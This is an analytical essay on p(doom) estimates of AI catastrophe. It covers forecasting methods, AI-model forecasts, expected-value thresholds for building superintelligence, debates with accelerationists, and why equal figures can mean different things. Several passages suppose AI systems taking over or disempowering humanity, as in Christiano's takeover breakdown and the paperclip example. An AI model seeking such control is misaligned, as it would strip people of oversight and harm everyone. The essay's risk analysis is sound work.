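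His simplest argument is that words like "unlikely" are imprecise. Suppose a team of engineers concludes that people are very unlikely to land on Mars by 2050. They could say the same of Pluto, which is harder to reach, and of the Andromeda galaxy, which would take new physics. "Unlikely" can also mean a 5% chance or a 25% chance, and a space agency might act differently on each. If the engineers gave a percentage, the agency wouldn't need to ask which they meant.

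Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that numbers communicate any better. They write that experts turn vague fears into percentages, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They cite Lina Khan, who considered herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%. They also say that 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimism, which puts their own threshold at roughly 0.015%. The size of their disagreement with Khan would be hard to convey in words alone, so the example somewhat helps Alexander's case.

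Alexander also denies that the figures are falsely precise. He reports that when superforecasters say 23%, the event happens closer to 23% of the time than 20%, so the last digit carries information. This is good evidence about the kinds of question they have had years of practice and feedback on. Nobody has shown that the same is true for AI extinction, and with estimates as far apart as those in the tournament, even the first digit is in doubt. Alexander concedes part of this when he says that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars or an impeachment.

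He adds that a probability doesn't have to show how much the speaker knows. Someone should give a 50% chance of heads to a coin they know is fair, to a coin biased in an unknown direction, and to a mystery device whose two outcomes a stranger has labelled heads and tails. Anyone who wants to know how much thought went into the figure can ask.

Alexander goes further and claims that a person who knows nothing should put the chance that AI destroys the world at 50%. *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, a podcast episode in reply, attacks his use of 50% and stresses the need to spell out assumptions. The criticism is fair. A person who divides the future into doom and no doom gets 50%, but one who divides it into extinction, permanent tyranny and neither gets two thirds, counting the first two as doom. Someone who knows nothing has no basis for choosing between these divisions. Alexander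 doesn't need the claim, though, because he adds that people know a good deal, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. That is a good reason to start with a low probability, but it doesn't determine how low. His own figure was 20% by 2100.

### Deciding without a number

A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The rule is worth its price if

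p × ½ × $1,000 billion > $1 billion

that is, if the chance p of the disaster is above 0.2%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower than that, even if no minister ever names a figure. It doesn't need a precise one, because every estimate between 1% and 50% leads to the same decision.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the larger the possible loss, the smaller the probability needed to justify stopping AI development altogether. A 1% chance is enough if billions of lives could be lost, and almost any chance is enough if the loss includes everyone who might ever be born. They compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs everything else. The problem is serious because people are worst at estimating very small probabilities.

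They also argue that in a democracy, a state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could reasonably accept, and that a stranger's hunch isn't such a reason. This is a strong argument against basing a law on somebody's p(doom), but it doesn't mean a podcast guest shouldn't share an estimate.

A commenter on the essay asked whether uncertainty cuts both ways. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and promise to argue for this in a later essay. That is also a judgement about the probability of an unprecedented event that has no reference class. They discuss at length why forecasts might be too high, but set aside reasons they might be too low, on the grounds that people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. This rule makes sense for debating new laws, but it is a poor way to estimate the risk.

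Safety advocates answered quickly. In Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), Shapira wrongly dismisses the essay as a simple misunderstanding of Bayesian reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander on the principle and object only to the quality of the estimates and their use in policy. Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus gives a better reply in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can see who keeps predicting AI progress correctly, and that governments can use them alongside other tools such as scenario planning.

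### A range instead of a point

Some people prefer to give a range, such as 1% to 30%, because a single figure seems too precise. Lohn (2026) formalizes this idea in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. He argues that giving one number confuses chance with ignorance.

Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The probability of rolling a star could be as low as 1/6, if none of the unseen faces has a star, or as high as 4/6, if all three do. If asked for a single number, you might say 1/3, because a third of the faces you have seen have a star. Lohn calls 1/6 the belief, meaning the strength of the evidence for a star, and 4/6 the plausibility, meaning what remains after subtracting the evidence against one, and he calls the gap between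 them ignorance.

For AI, he would divide an expert's confidence into certainty that catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to one. The ordinary probability depends only on C and N:

p = C / (C + N)

An expert with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and I = 0 gets 25%. An expert who knows almost nothing, with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996, also gets 25%.

Alexander would say that 25% is the right figure for both and that a listener can always ask how much they know. That is true for a single bet, but how much they know matters once more evidence arrives. After ten heads in a row, the chance of heads on the next toss is still 50% for a coin you know to be fair, but about 92% for a coin that was equally likely to have any bias. So two people who both say 25% today might react very differently to the next alarming incident, and it would be useful to know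 that beforehand.

Giving a wide range is an honest way to admit ignorance, but it can also be a way to avoid the question. Lohn's second expert gives a range from a belief of 0.1% to a plausibility of 99.7%, which no outcome could show to be wrong. Someone who has to make a decision must still choose which probability in the range to act on.

The method also makes it harder to combine opinions. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. Their combined belief in catastrophe is 32% if the rest of their confidence is ignorance, but 3% or 4%, depending on which rule he uses, if the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe. He admits that he is still trying to quantify the unknowable, and that experts have had more practice with probabilities. He advises policymakers to keep asking for the probability, and then to ask how strong the evidence is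 for catastrophe and how strong it is against.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

Tetlock is now part of an attempt to tie the question to things people can observe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) announced the Automated AI Risk Outlook in September. The forecasters are AI models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic at the launch. Each searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The institute publishes the median and repeats the exercise every week.

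The main forecast is for an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or more than 800 million people, with AI as the proximate cause. The institute had put a similar question to human experts a few months earlier:

| Deadline | AI models, September 2026 | Human experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

Harford's October column reports the models' figures as less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The weekly updates probably explain the difference. For a disaster of the same size from any cause, the models' estimate was 8.5% by 2050.

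None of these is a p(doom) in the strict sense, since humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its people. The main forecast also excludes futures in which machines take permanent control without killing many people, because the models forecast those separately. The 6% is therefore not comparable to Hubinger's figure, which was for the death of everyone.

The models also forecast smaller disasters, such as AI incidents that cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. These forecasts are more promising because people would see such disasters happen, and Harford suggests that the smaller disasters might reveal something about the larger risks. Astronomers use small asteroids in roughly this way, but a large asteroid obeys the same physics as a small one, whereas future AI may behave quite differently from today's. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by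 the blogger titotal, argues that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe current systems, not the later ones people worry about. Even so, good scores on the smaller harms would at least show who understands how AI goes wrong.

AI models have become good forecasters in general. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that they are statistically level with skilled humans on ForecastBench, the institute's standard test. A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, agrees that they have become good, but says that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical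 challenges, by the end of the year. AI solved one in September. When forecasters are well calibrated, about one in twenty of the events they give a 5% chance will happen, so this miss means little by itself. Even many misses are weaker evidence than they look, because a single burst of unexpected progress can make dozens of forecasts wrong at once. But when forecasters underestimate progress every year, it is reasonable to suspect a bias.

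The models may not be very independent of the people they are supposed to improve on, either, because when they search the web for evidence about AI catastrophe, they will probably find earlier estimates of it. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that the published medians from the 2022 tournament would become an anchor for later forecasters. The models also disagree with one another, with estimates for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%.

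Harford doubts that an accurate number would be enough. He retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether that power would come from mainframes or laptops. Even with a perfect forecast, the company would have built the wrong machines. Similarly, a government that accepted the 6% estimate still wouldn't know whether to spend money on vaccines or on keeping AI out of the power grid.

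### Untestable, poorly supported or meaningless?

Andreessen is right that nobody can test a probability of human extinction. But his own 0% can't be tested either, so this is no reason to prefer low figures.

Any exact figure is also poorly supported. Harford quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Nobody could justify choosing 10% over 8%. But a figure of one in a billion would need better support than 10% does, because it implies near certainty that people will never build a dangerous superintelligence or will always control it. The lack of evidence therefore counts against extreme confidence in either direction.

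A probability of AI catastrophe is meaningful, though King says he has heard accelerationists claim otherwise. Someone who says 10% is as confident of catastrophe as of drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. Anyone who understands that comparison can understand the estimate, and can see that a person who gives extinction a 5% chance by 2050 and a 2% chance by 2100 has made a mistake, because the longer period includes the shorter one.

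## What happens when safety advocates ask accelerationists for their number?

Safety advocates make the reverse demand when they ask a person who rejects or mocks p(doom) to state a figure of their own. They argue that accelerationists who dislike p(doom) are already committed to a view of the danger, because they want people to build AI as fast as possible. On this argument, anyone who urges speed must think the chance of catastrophe is below some level, so they may as well say what they think it is.

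Debaters nearly always ask accelerationists how likely they think a catastrophe is. It would often be more useful to ask how likely a catastrophe would have to be before they wanted to stop. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, comes close to asking this in his introduction to the episode *roon's Heroic Duty*, where he wonders what p(doom) the people at OpenAI are asking the rest of humanity to accept.

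### How much risk is too much?

Suppose that building superintelligence successfully would be worth G, and that a catastrophe would cost L. Both are measured against a world that never builds it, which counts as zero. If the chance of catastrophe is p, the expected value of building is

(1 − p) × G − p × L

Building beats not building when this is above zero, which means when

p < G / (G + L)

If a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as success would be good, the gamble is worth taking only if p(doom) is below 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. An accelerationist who accepts those stakes and thinks the gamble is worth taking must therefore put p(doom) below 1%.

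The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If L is only as large as G, it rises to 50%. Axios points out that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane or a drug, but a patient with a month to live might sensibly take a drug that kills one person in ten. Accelerationists tend to see humanity as being in that patient's position. Verdon tells Manifold that nobody can estimate what we would lose by stopping AI now. That would justify a very high threshold if this were our only chance to build it. But a catastrophe would also prevent us from getting the same benefits later, so a larger G usually means a larger L.

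Accelerationists have a better reply, which is that not building is dangerous too. A civilisation without superintelligence might fall to a pandemic or a nuclear war that AI could have prevented. If the chance of a comparable loss without AI is q, then not building has an expected value of −q × L, and the threshold becomes

p < (G + q × L) / (G + L)

With L at 99 times G and q at 5%, this comes to about 6%.

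| How bad catastrophe is, compared with how good success is | Threshold if not building is safe | Threshold if not building has a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 50% | 52.5% |
| 9 times | 10% | 14.5% |
| 99 times | 1% | 6% |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 5.1% |

When the stakes are very high, the threshold is barely above q, and the question is whether building is more dangerous than not building. This is a strong reply, but it makes q as important as p. An accelerationist who uses it has to estimate the chance of another unprecedented disaster, and can't also claim that such estimates are meaningless. The formula also favors accelerationists by assuming that a successful AI would remove the other dangers completely. If it removed only half of that 5%, the threshold would fall from 6% to about 3.5%.

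Many safety advocates want to delay superintelligence rather than give it up forever. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would end all death the day it arrived, a ten-year delay would lead to 600 million deaths, or about 7% of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of killing everyone by more than seven percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a cut of less than one point would be enough. The accelerationists' case is therefore much stronger than their opponents usually allow if AI would prevent nearly all deaths and ten more years of safety research would do little to reduce the risk.

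### Ways out of the argument

An accelerationist can accept all this arithmetic without having a precise p(doom). Someone can be sure that p is under 1% without knowing whether it is 0.5% or 0.005%. So a safety advocate who asks an accelerationist for a number is entitled only to an upper limit.

Some people also reject expected-value reasoning for questions like this. A libertarian may hold that people have a right to build what they like until somebody shows that it will harm others, much as most of us defend free speech without first adding up its harms. But if rights take priority over expected value, so do the rights of the billions of people who never agreed to the risk.

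Others think that slowing down wouldn't work. Verdon says on Manifold that even if America and China agreed to pause AI development, both would secretly carry on because they had too much to gain. If he is right, a pause wouldn't lower p, and it might raise it by leaving the work to whoever is best at evading the agreement. Someone who believed this could put p at 30% and still oppose a pause. But this argument against a pause doesn't stop anyone from answering the question.

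### Zero, and less likely than an asteroid

The 0% attributed to the accelerationist Marc Andreessen comes from "Among the A.I. Doomsayers", a March 2024 article by Andrew Marantz in *The New Yorker*. Andreessen had given his reasons in a June 2023 essay, which Fortune (2023) described as an almost 7,000-word manifesto for much larger and faster AI development. He wrote that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity is a "category error", because AI is code that people own and control, and will no more come alive than a toaster will.

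That argument, if right, would justify an answer of zero only for the risk that an AI decides to kill people. The same essay accepts that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things, which could include designing a virus. Andreessen may well think that good people with AI would stop them, but that is a forecast, which can't justify a probability of exactly zero.

Yann LeCun prefers to answer with a comparison, and his best-known one is that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe us out. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth about once in a hundred million years, so the chance in any one century is around one in a million. The figure usually listed for him is "less than 0.01%", an upper limit about a hundred times higher than that.

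In 2026 LeCun chose a different comparison. Axios reports that he called any guess a wild one, but said doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This is a much weaker claim than his earlier one, because some people think nuclear war is quite likely. Shapira has suggested that the risk was 1% to 2% a year during the cold war, and at 1% a year the chance over a century is 63%. Someone with a p(doom) of 5% could therefore agree with LeCun's newer comparison, though many safety advocates would expect a lower number from an ally of his.

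There is no sign that LeCun himself has changed his mind. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he says that fears of extinction are wrong and "extremely destructive", because they are making some high school students depressed. He probably just picked a comparison that people would find vivid, but it is only as informative as their knowledge of the other risk, and very few know the odds of a nuclear holocaust.

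### How roon got below 1%

The pseudonymous OpenAI employee roon, who has a large following on Twitter, is a mild accelerationist. He avoids labels, but told Shapira in late 2024 that although his politics had changed several times, he had always favoured whatever sped up technological progress. When Shapira asked for his p(doom), roon said that he had "studiously tried" not to have one.

The exchange that followed in The Cognitive Revolution's recording shows how to get an answer from someone who doesn't want to give one. Roon asked what doom meant, and Shapira defined it as the loss of most of the value in human life today. Roon thought the chance of that was pretty low, but was reluctant to give a number because it would be badly calibrated and he would regret it within a week. Shapira then mentioned that Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI, once gave a range of 10% to 90%.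 Roon said he was definitely below 10%. Asked whether he was above 1%, he said it depended on the day, then settled on "likely less than 1%", but certainly more than zero.

Shapira needed two questions to get from a refusal to a usable upper limit. Roon could answer without claiming to know the exact figure, because it is easier to say whether a probability is above or below a threshold than to pick an exact number. However, Shapira chose the thresholds, and someone who hears "10 to 90%" first may give a different answer from someone who hears "one in a million" first. Even with some anchoring, the answer is still more informative than "pretty low".

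The conversation moved on to nuclear weapons. Shapira argued that humanity keeps inventing powerful technologies and that one of them may eventually destroy it. He cited the cold war's near misses, such as Soviet submarine officer Vasily Arkhipov's vote against firing a nuclear torpedo. Roon replied that if there were ten or twenty near misses and no war, perhaps they weren't so near. He has a point. If ten crises had each had a 50% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of surviving them all would have been about one in a thousand, but if each had a 5% chance, it would have been about 60%. That would still have left a worrying 40% chance of nuclear war. Shapira compared himself to a poker player who wins the pot and knows he should have folded, and Roon agreed that people had played the wrong hand many times.

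Shapira then asked roon if he would sign the 2023 statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. "Oh, obviously," he said. He added that it would be logically incoherent to think AI could end up running the whole world but posed no existential risk. He didn't name Andreessen, but this is a fair objection to anyone who says zero. Although his own number was low, he also favoured some international framework for handling the danger.

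Labenz thought the evidence for a figure below 1% was much weaker than roon supposed. He traced roon's optimism to three beliefs: AI models pick up human values from the text they learn from, competing AIs will restrain one another, and the good guys will build powerful AI first. Labenz took the first seriously and was most suspicious of the last, because people who divide the world into good guys and bad guys seldom check which group they belong to. He could make these objections only because roon had given an answer and explained it.

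### Verdon and the dangers of standing still

Verdon has debated two prominent safety advocates at length. The first was Shapira, in September 2023, in a live audio discussion on X that lasted almost four hours and included several other members of e/acc. Shapira (2025) republished the recording on 30 December, with a list of chapters, as *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army*. One chapter, "The 5% Probability of Doom by GPT-5", begins about a minute after Verdon joins. The figure probably wasn't Verdon's, since he told Lex Fridman three months later that he had no p(doom). Six minutes after that chapter begins, the discussion is about chaos theory and the limits of prediction, an argument Verdon also made to Fridman.

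OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and the world didn't end, which is only very weak evidence against a forecast of 5%.

Shapira says his opponents have a rule that accelerating a new technology always has the highest expected value, and that a disastrous superintelligence would be an "illegal exception" to it. If that is fair, they believe that p is below the threshold for every technology, including ones that nobody has invented yet. It is hard to see how they could know this in advance. Shapira is otherwise keen on technology, and the recording's last chapter is about why he is "e/acc at heart", but he wants a single exception to the rule, for superintelligence.

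Connor Leahy challenged the rule itself when he debated Verdon on the podcast MLStreetTalk in early 2024. None of the episode's chapters is about p(doom). The debate opens with whether society should ban any technology at all, then moves to leaded petrol and a method for causing false vacuum collapse. Some physicists suspect that empty space isn't in its lowest energy state. If they are right, a large enough disturbance could start a collapse that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. A few minutes later, Leahy and Verdon discuss their tolerance for risk. They turn to AI almost an hour into the debate.

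This order makes sense because someone who would ban a machine that was certain to destroy the universe accepts that there is a threshold somewhere. The rest of the argument is about where it lies and whether AI is above it. Leahy's approach also avoids the objection that nobody can calculate p, because the person posing a thought experiment can stipulate it. Its weakness is that an hour spent on hypothetical physics leaves less time for AI, which is the case people care about. The discussion of risk tolerance lasted about two and a half minutes before the two moved on to growth and value.

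Verdon answers the reverse demand by arguing that stagnation is the real doom. On Manifold he sums this up as "accelerate or die". Asked for a nightmare, he describes a world government that persuades people AI is too dangerous for them to have, keeps the only powerful one for itself and uses it to manufacture consent. In his scenario, progress stops, and when an asteroid eventually arrives, this timid civilisation cannot deflect it.

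In the formula's terms, Verdon is making a claim about q. If a world that doesn't accelerate is certain to die, q is 100%, and so is the threshold. It would then make sense to build AI however dangerous it was, because any chance of survival would be better than none.

Asteroids of that size are so rare that waiting a hundred years to build AI would add about one in a million to the risk. Verdon also warns that species which stop adapting die out, but that usually takes far longer than any pause safety advocates propose. Both arguments are good reasons not to give up advanced technology for ever, but they give very little reason to hurry.

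Tyranny is more urgent, and permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe in the strict sense, so Verdon can fairly count it. His host, Steve Hsu, explains the reasoning: if even Singapore keeps building AI, it wins, so controlling AI requires a world government, and whoever runs that government can control everyone else. The weakest step is the claim that control requires a world government. Countries have restricted biological weapons and ozone-depleting gases without one, though they would be more tempted to cheat on AI restrictions. Verdon could make his case much stronger by saying how likely he thinks a pause is to end in tyranny. A safety advocate could then compare that with the risk of going ahead.

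### Lumpenspace gives a high number and doesn't mind

Lumpenspace, an accelerationist with about 22,000 Twitter followers, studied mathematics and linguistics and organised a conference called the Delight Nexus. He doesn't count himself a follower of Verdon. He cares little about thermodynamics and says he is on "Team Intelligence". In *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, Shapira first gives his own estimate, a 50% chance that we will all be dead by 2050, then asks for Lumpenspace's.

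Lumpenspace immediately puts the chance that nothing of value will exist in the universe at close to zero, and the chance that no biological humans will exist at "close to 30 maybe". He expects this within about two generations and hopes it won't take too long. He prefers the word "superseded" to Shapira's "eliminated". He values some things about humanity, but very few of the ones we share with monkeys.

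Lumpenspace's 30% is higher than the 10% to 20% that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most famous people warning about AI, gave CNN in August 2026. Lumpenspace doesn't regard the event as a loss, so a high number doesn't embarrass him, contrary to the assumption behind the reverse demand. If L is zero, the threshold is 100%. Safety advocates who ask only for a probability won't learn whether an accelerationist sees the event as a loss. Shapira did well to ask next whether Lumpenspace saw that future as "generally kind of fine and good", and Lumpenspace said yes.

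Shapira and Lumpenspace spent about half a minute on the two figures and most of the remaining hour on what a superintelligence would want. Shapira accepts the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about making paperclips. Lumpenspace rejects it. He says that interest in becoming smarter increases from ants to cats to people, and that anything that pursues another goal will lose to rivals that pursue intelligence. He also thinks a universe full of paperclips won't happen because it would be boring.

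Lumpenspace's best argument is the one from competition, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would have interesting goals. A machine whose goal was to make paperclips would also try to become more intelligent, because that would help it make more of them. It could win every competition and still have a dull goal. Lumpenspace also insists that nobody can predict how a superintelligence would think, and he mocks Shapira's comparison with a chess program whose victory is predictable even though its moves aren't. Yet his claim that "it won't be boring" is the same kind of prediction, and he can't be nearly certain about the goals of something so far beyond his understanding.

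Lumpenspace is more persuasive about the past. He argues that *Australopithecus*, an ape-like ancestor of ours, would have found a modern city terrifying, and he is very glad that it didn't manage to "align" us to its own tastes. Shapira replies that if you described modern life to everyone who has ever lived, at least a fifth would approve of it overall, even if they hated parts of it. Neither of them can check how people from the past would respond. Shapira says he would accept non-human successors too, but only if their values were a slightly changed version of ours and not a complete break from them. Lumpenspace accepts that his view implies the machines' future would be fine even though people today would think it was bad.

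Most people would presumably want a say in that. But he was candid, and talking with him for an hour was a better use of a safety advocate's time than arguing again about whether an estimate of 30% is scientific.

### "Then why don't you bet on it?"

Accelerationists, in turn, demand that doomers bet on their numbers if they really believe them, for example by shorting the stock market. To short a share, a trader borrows it, sells it, and hopes to buy it back more cheaply before returning it. The usual reply is that nobody would be left to collect the winnings, which also answers Verdon's jibe about trading.

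Shorting would be a poor bet even for someone who expected to live just long enough to collect. In most accounts of how AI might destroy us, it first becomes enormously capable and profitable, so AI companies' shares would rise until shortly before the end. Someone with a high p(doom) might sensibly buy them. On a livestream in May 2026, Shapira (2026) discussed a big rally in Google's shares that he had predicted, and asked whether Anthropic was a good investment. This isn't hypocritical, since he calls himself a techno-optimist in the short term in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*.

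Verdon uses the stock market to make the opposite point. He says on Manifold that people who stay out of the market keep their money safe but never grow it, while those who take calculated risks see their wealth compound. But calculating a risk requires estimating its probability, and Verdon has no p(doom). Compounding also works only for investors who avoid ruin. Someone who doubles their money every year, with a 10% chance each year of losing everything for good, has about a 12% chance of having any money left after twenty years. Sensible investors avoid ruin by never staking everything they have, but humanity can't keep part of itself out of the risk.

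A bet on extinction can work if the person predicting it is paid first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought the fears were overblown, paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 1 January 2030.

This amounts to a loan that the borrower repays only if humanity survives. Doubling in thirteen years is about 5.5% interest a year above inflation. Suppose that, leaving doom aside, Yudkowsky valued $100 in 2017 as much as $129 in 2030, which is a discount rate of 2% a year. His expected repayment was $200 times the chance of survival, so the deal was worth taking only if he put the chance of doom by 2030 above about 35%. Someone with the same discount rate and a p(doom) of 10% should have turned it down. Bets like this can therefore test whether someone who claims to expect the end very soon believes it, but they can't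 distinguish a p(doom) of 10% from one of 1%, because at that level the interest rate matters more than the risk.

Even this bet is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believed. Caplan was known for never losing a bet, and Yudkowsky said he had proposed this one partly as a joke, so that Caplan's winning streak would help keep the world alive.

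## Do people who give the same number mean the same thing?

Liron Shapira, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving have all put p(doom) at about 50%. Shapira means the chance that everyone will be dead by 2050. Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, means the chance that humanity will have permanently ruined its future within ten years of building powerful AI, although most people might still be alive. Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute, means the chance of doom if people create superintelligence. His figure doesn't account for how likely they are to create it.

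A percentage alone doesn't specify which outcome it covers, by when, or on what condition. It also doesn't show whether the speaker is giving a personal judgement or one adjusted for what other people think. Changing any of these can make the number several times larger or smaller, even if the speaker's beliefs about AI stay the same.

### One set of beliefs, six answers

Suppose a researcher called Ana gives a 60% chance that superintelligence will arrive this century, and a 30% chance that it will arrive within ten years. If it arrives, she gives a 25% chance that it takes over. If it takes over, she gives a 40% chance that humanity dies out. Without a takeover, she gives a 10% chance of some other permanent loss, such as a tyranny that nobody can remove.

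She can truthfully give any of these answers:

| Question | Calculation | Ana's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI wipe us out within ten years? | 30% × 25% × 40% | 3% |
| Will AI wipe us out this century? | 60% × 25% × 40% | 6% |
| Will AI take over this century? | 60% × 25% | 15% |
| Will AI cost humanity its future in any way this century? | 60% × (25% + 75% × 10%) | 19.5% |
| If superintelligence arrives, will it take over? | 25% | 25% |
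| If superintelligence arrives, will it cost humanity its future in any way? | 25% + 75% × 10% | 32.5% |

(The table counts every takeover as a permanent loss, and assumes that the bad outcomes follow soon after superintelligence arrives.)

Her highest answer is almost eleven times her lowest. At 3% she would fall outside the "sane zone" that Shapira described to Destiny, and at 32.5% most accelerationists would call her a doomer. She could also pick whichever figure suited her audience without lying.

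People with very different beliefs can also give the same number. Ana and Ben both put the chance of a takeover this century at 15%, but Ben does so because he thinks superintelligence has only a 15% chance of arriving this century and would certainly take over if it did. If they learned that a company was about to finish building a superintelligence, Ana would raise her estimate to 25% and Ben would raise his to nearly 100%.

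The difference matters for the reverse demand, because the p in the threshold for when building superintelligence is worth the risk was the chance of catastrophe if people build it. An accelerationist who says 1% because they think superintelligence isn't coming this century is answering a different question, and might agree with Ben about what would happen if it came.

### Which outcome?

Christiano published a real version of Ana's table in April 2023, after quoting a few numbers on a podcast and seeing people misinterpret them. He uses "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

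| Outcome | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

These estimates overlap. The 22% for takeover consists of 15% for a takeover by AI that people built and 7% for a later takeover by AI that other AI built. Of the 20% for mass death, 11 percentage points come from a takeover and 9 from other causes, such as a more destructive war. He gets to 46% by adding those 9 points to the 22%, plus another 15 for failures such as a permanent dystopia or people driving themselves crazy.

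In fewer than half of Christiano's ruined futures, most people die within the ten years, and about half involve no takeover. He puts the chance that an AI takeover will kill most of us at 11%, less than a quarter of his headline figure of 46%. He warns that his numbers have "0.5 significant figures", since he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next. But 11% and 46% differ because they answer different questions.

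Six days after he published this explanation, *The Independent* still ran the headline "ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'". Wikipedia also lists him at 50%, but gives part of the breakdown in a footnote.

Dario Amodei's number is harder to interpret. In September 2025 he said there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", and Axios reports his range as 10% to 25% for "a catastrophic outcome". Both phrases could describe outcomes that leave most people, or even everyone, alive, so PauseAI's comparison with Russian roulette is fair only if he meant extinction.

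The choice of outcome can also make a small disagreement look large. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, told Shapira in 2025 that his p(doom) was about 12% and that his chance of extinction by 2050 was at least 9%. A LessWrong user objected that this made extinction by 2050 far too large a share of doom, at three quarters or more. The user's figures were 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050. The user's p(doom) is five times Buterin's, yet they almost agree on the chance of extinction by 2050. They disagree mainly about what happens later, or about futures in which people survive without control of their own fate.

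### By when?

If the risk of a catastrophe were the same every year, the chance over n years would be

P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

where r is the yearly risk. A 10% chance over ten years would then grow to about 54% by 2100. So a person who gives 10% for the next decade, roughly as Evan Hubinger does, and a person who gives 50% for the rest of the century could hold the same view.

People who give the same number may mean different things, because the yearly risk probably won't stay constant. Someone may think that nearly all the danger falls in the few years after superintelligence arrives, and that humanity will be fairly safe if it survives them. That person's estimate might rise only from 10% by 2036 to 12% by 2100. Converting a figure for one date into a figure for the other requires knowing when the speaker expects the danger to peak.

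Christiano counts from the arrival of powerful AI instead of using calendar dates. This lets him estimate the danger without predicting how fast the technology will progress, but his 46% can't be compared directly with Shapira's 50% by 2050. If Christiano thought there was an even chance of powerful AI by 2040, his figure for a ruined future by 2050 would be a little above 23%.

### On what condition?

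Irving's 50% is conditional on superintelligence, but Yoshua Bengio's 20%, from 2023, is not. Bengio told ABC News that he had based it partly on a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI or people would turn the technology against humanity at scale. His conditional figure was therefore close to Irving's, although human-level AI isn't superintelligence and the two may have had different catastrophes in mind.

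A less obvious condition is how hard people try to prevent the catastrophe. Christiano's 22% for a takeover assumes a realistic effort. When a reader asked what the figure would be with no effort, he first suggested 50%, then said that was closer to his estimate for a takeover by AI that humans built themselves, which he normally put at 15%. The reader's own estimate, if all safeguards proved inadequate, was over 95%. Christiano thought they really disagreed, but also that nobody could define "no effort" exactly, because companies would take some precautions just to sell a working product.

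A safety advocate who expects governments to act on warnings should give a lower p(doom) than one who expects governments to ignore them, even if they agree completely about the technology. The more hopeful advocate can then sound less worried about AI, which is awkward for someone trying to warn the public.

### Whose judgement?

Geoffrey Hinton gave two numbers at a question-and-answer session with the research organisation METR in June 2024. He said he thought the existential risk was "more than 50%", but that he didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. His other number, 10% to 20%, took into account the opinions of everybody he knew, and is the one the press normally quotes.

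Adjusting a belief in this way can be sensible. If several capable people have seen the same evidence and reached a lower number, that is some reason to think you have made a mistake. But the adjusted number depends on whose opinions you include and how you combine them. Suppose Ana's own estimate is 19.5% and she wants to give equal weight to a colleague's estimate of 1%. The ordinary average is about 10%. If she averages the logarithms of their odds instead, as some forecasters prefer, she gets about 5%.

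Figures adjusted for other people's views also understate disagreement. If one expert's own judgement is 60% and nine others are at 5%, their average is 10.5%. If each moves halfway towards that average before speaking, the average stays the same, but the first expert now says about 35% and the others about 8%, so the gap between them looks half as large as it is. Hinton's 10% to 20% already takes account of sceptics such as Yann LeCun, so averaging it with LeCun's number counts LeCun twice. Unadjusted figures are better for combining several opinions.

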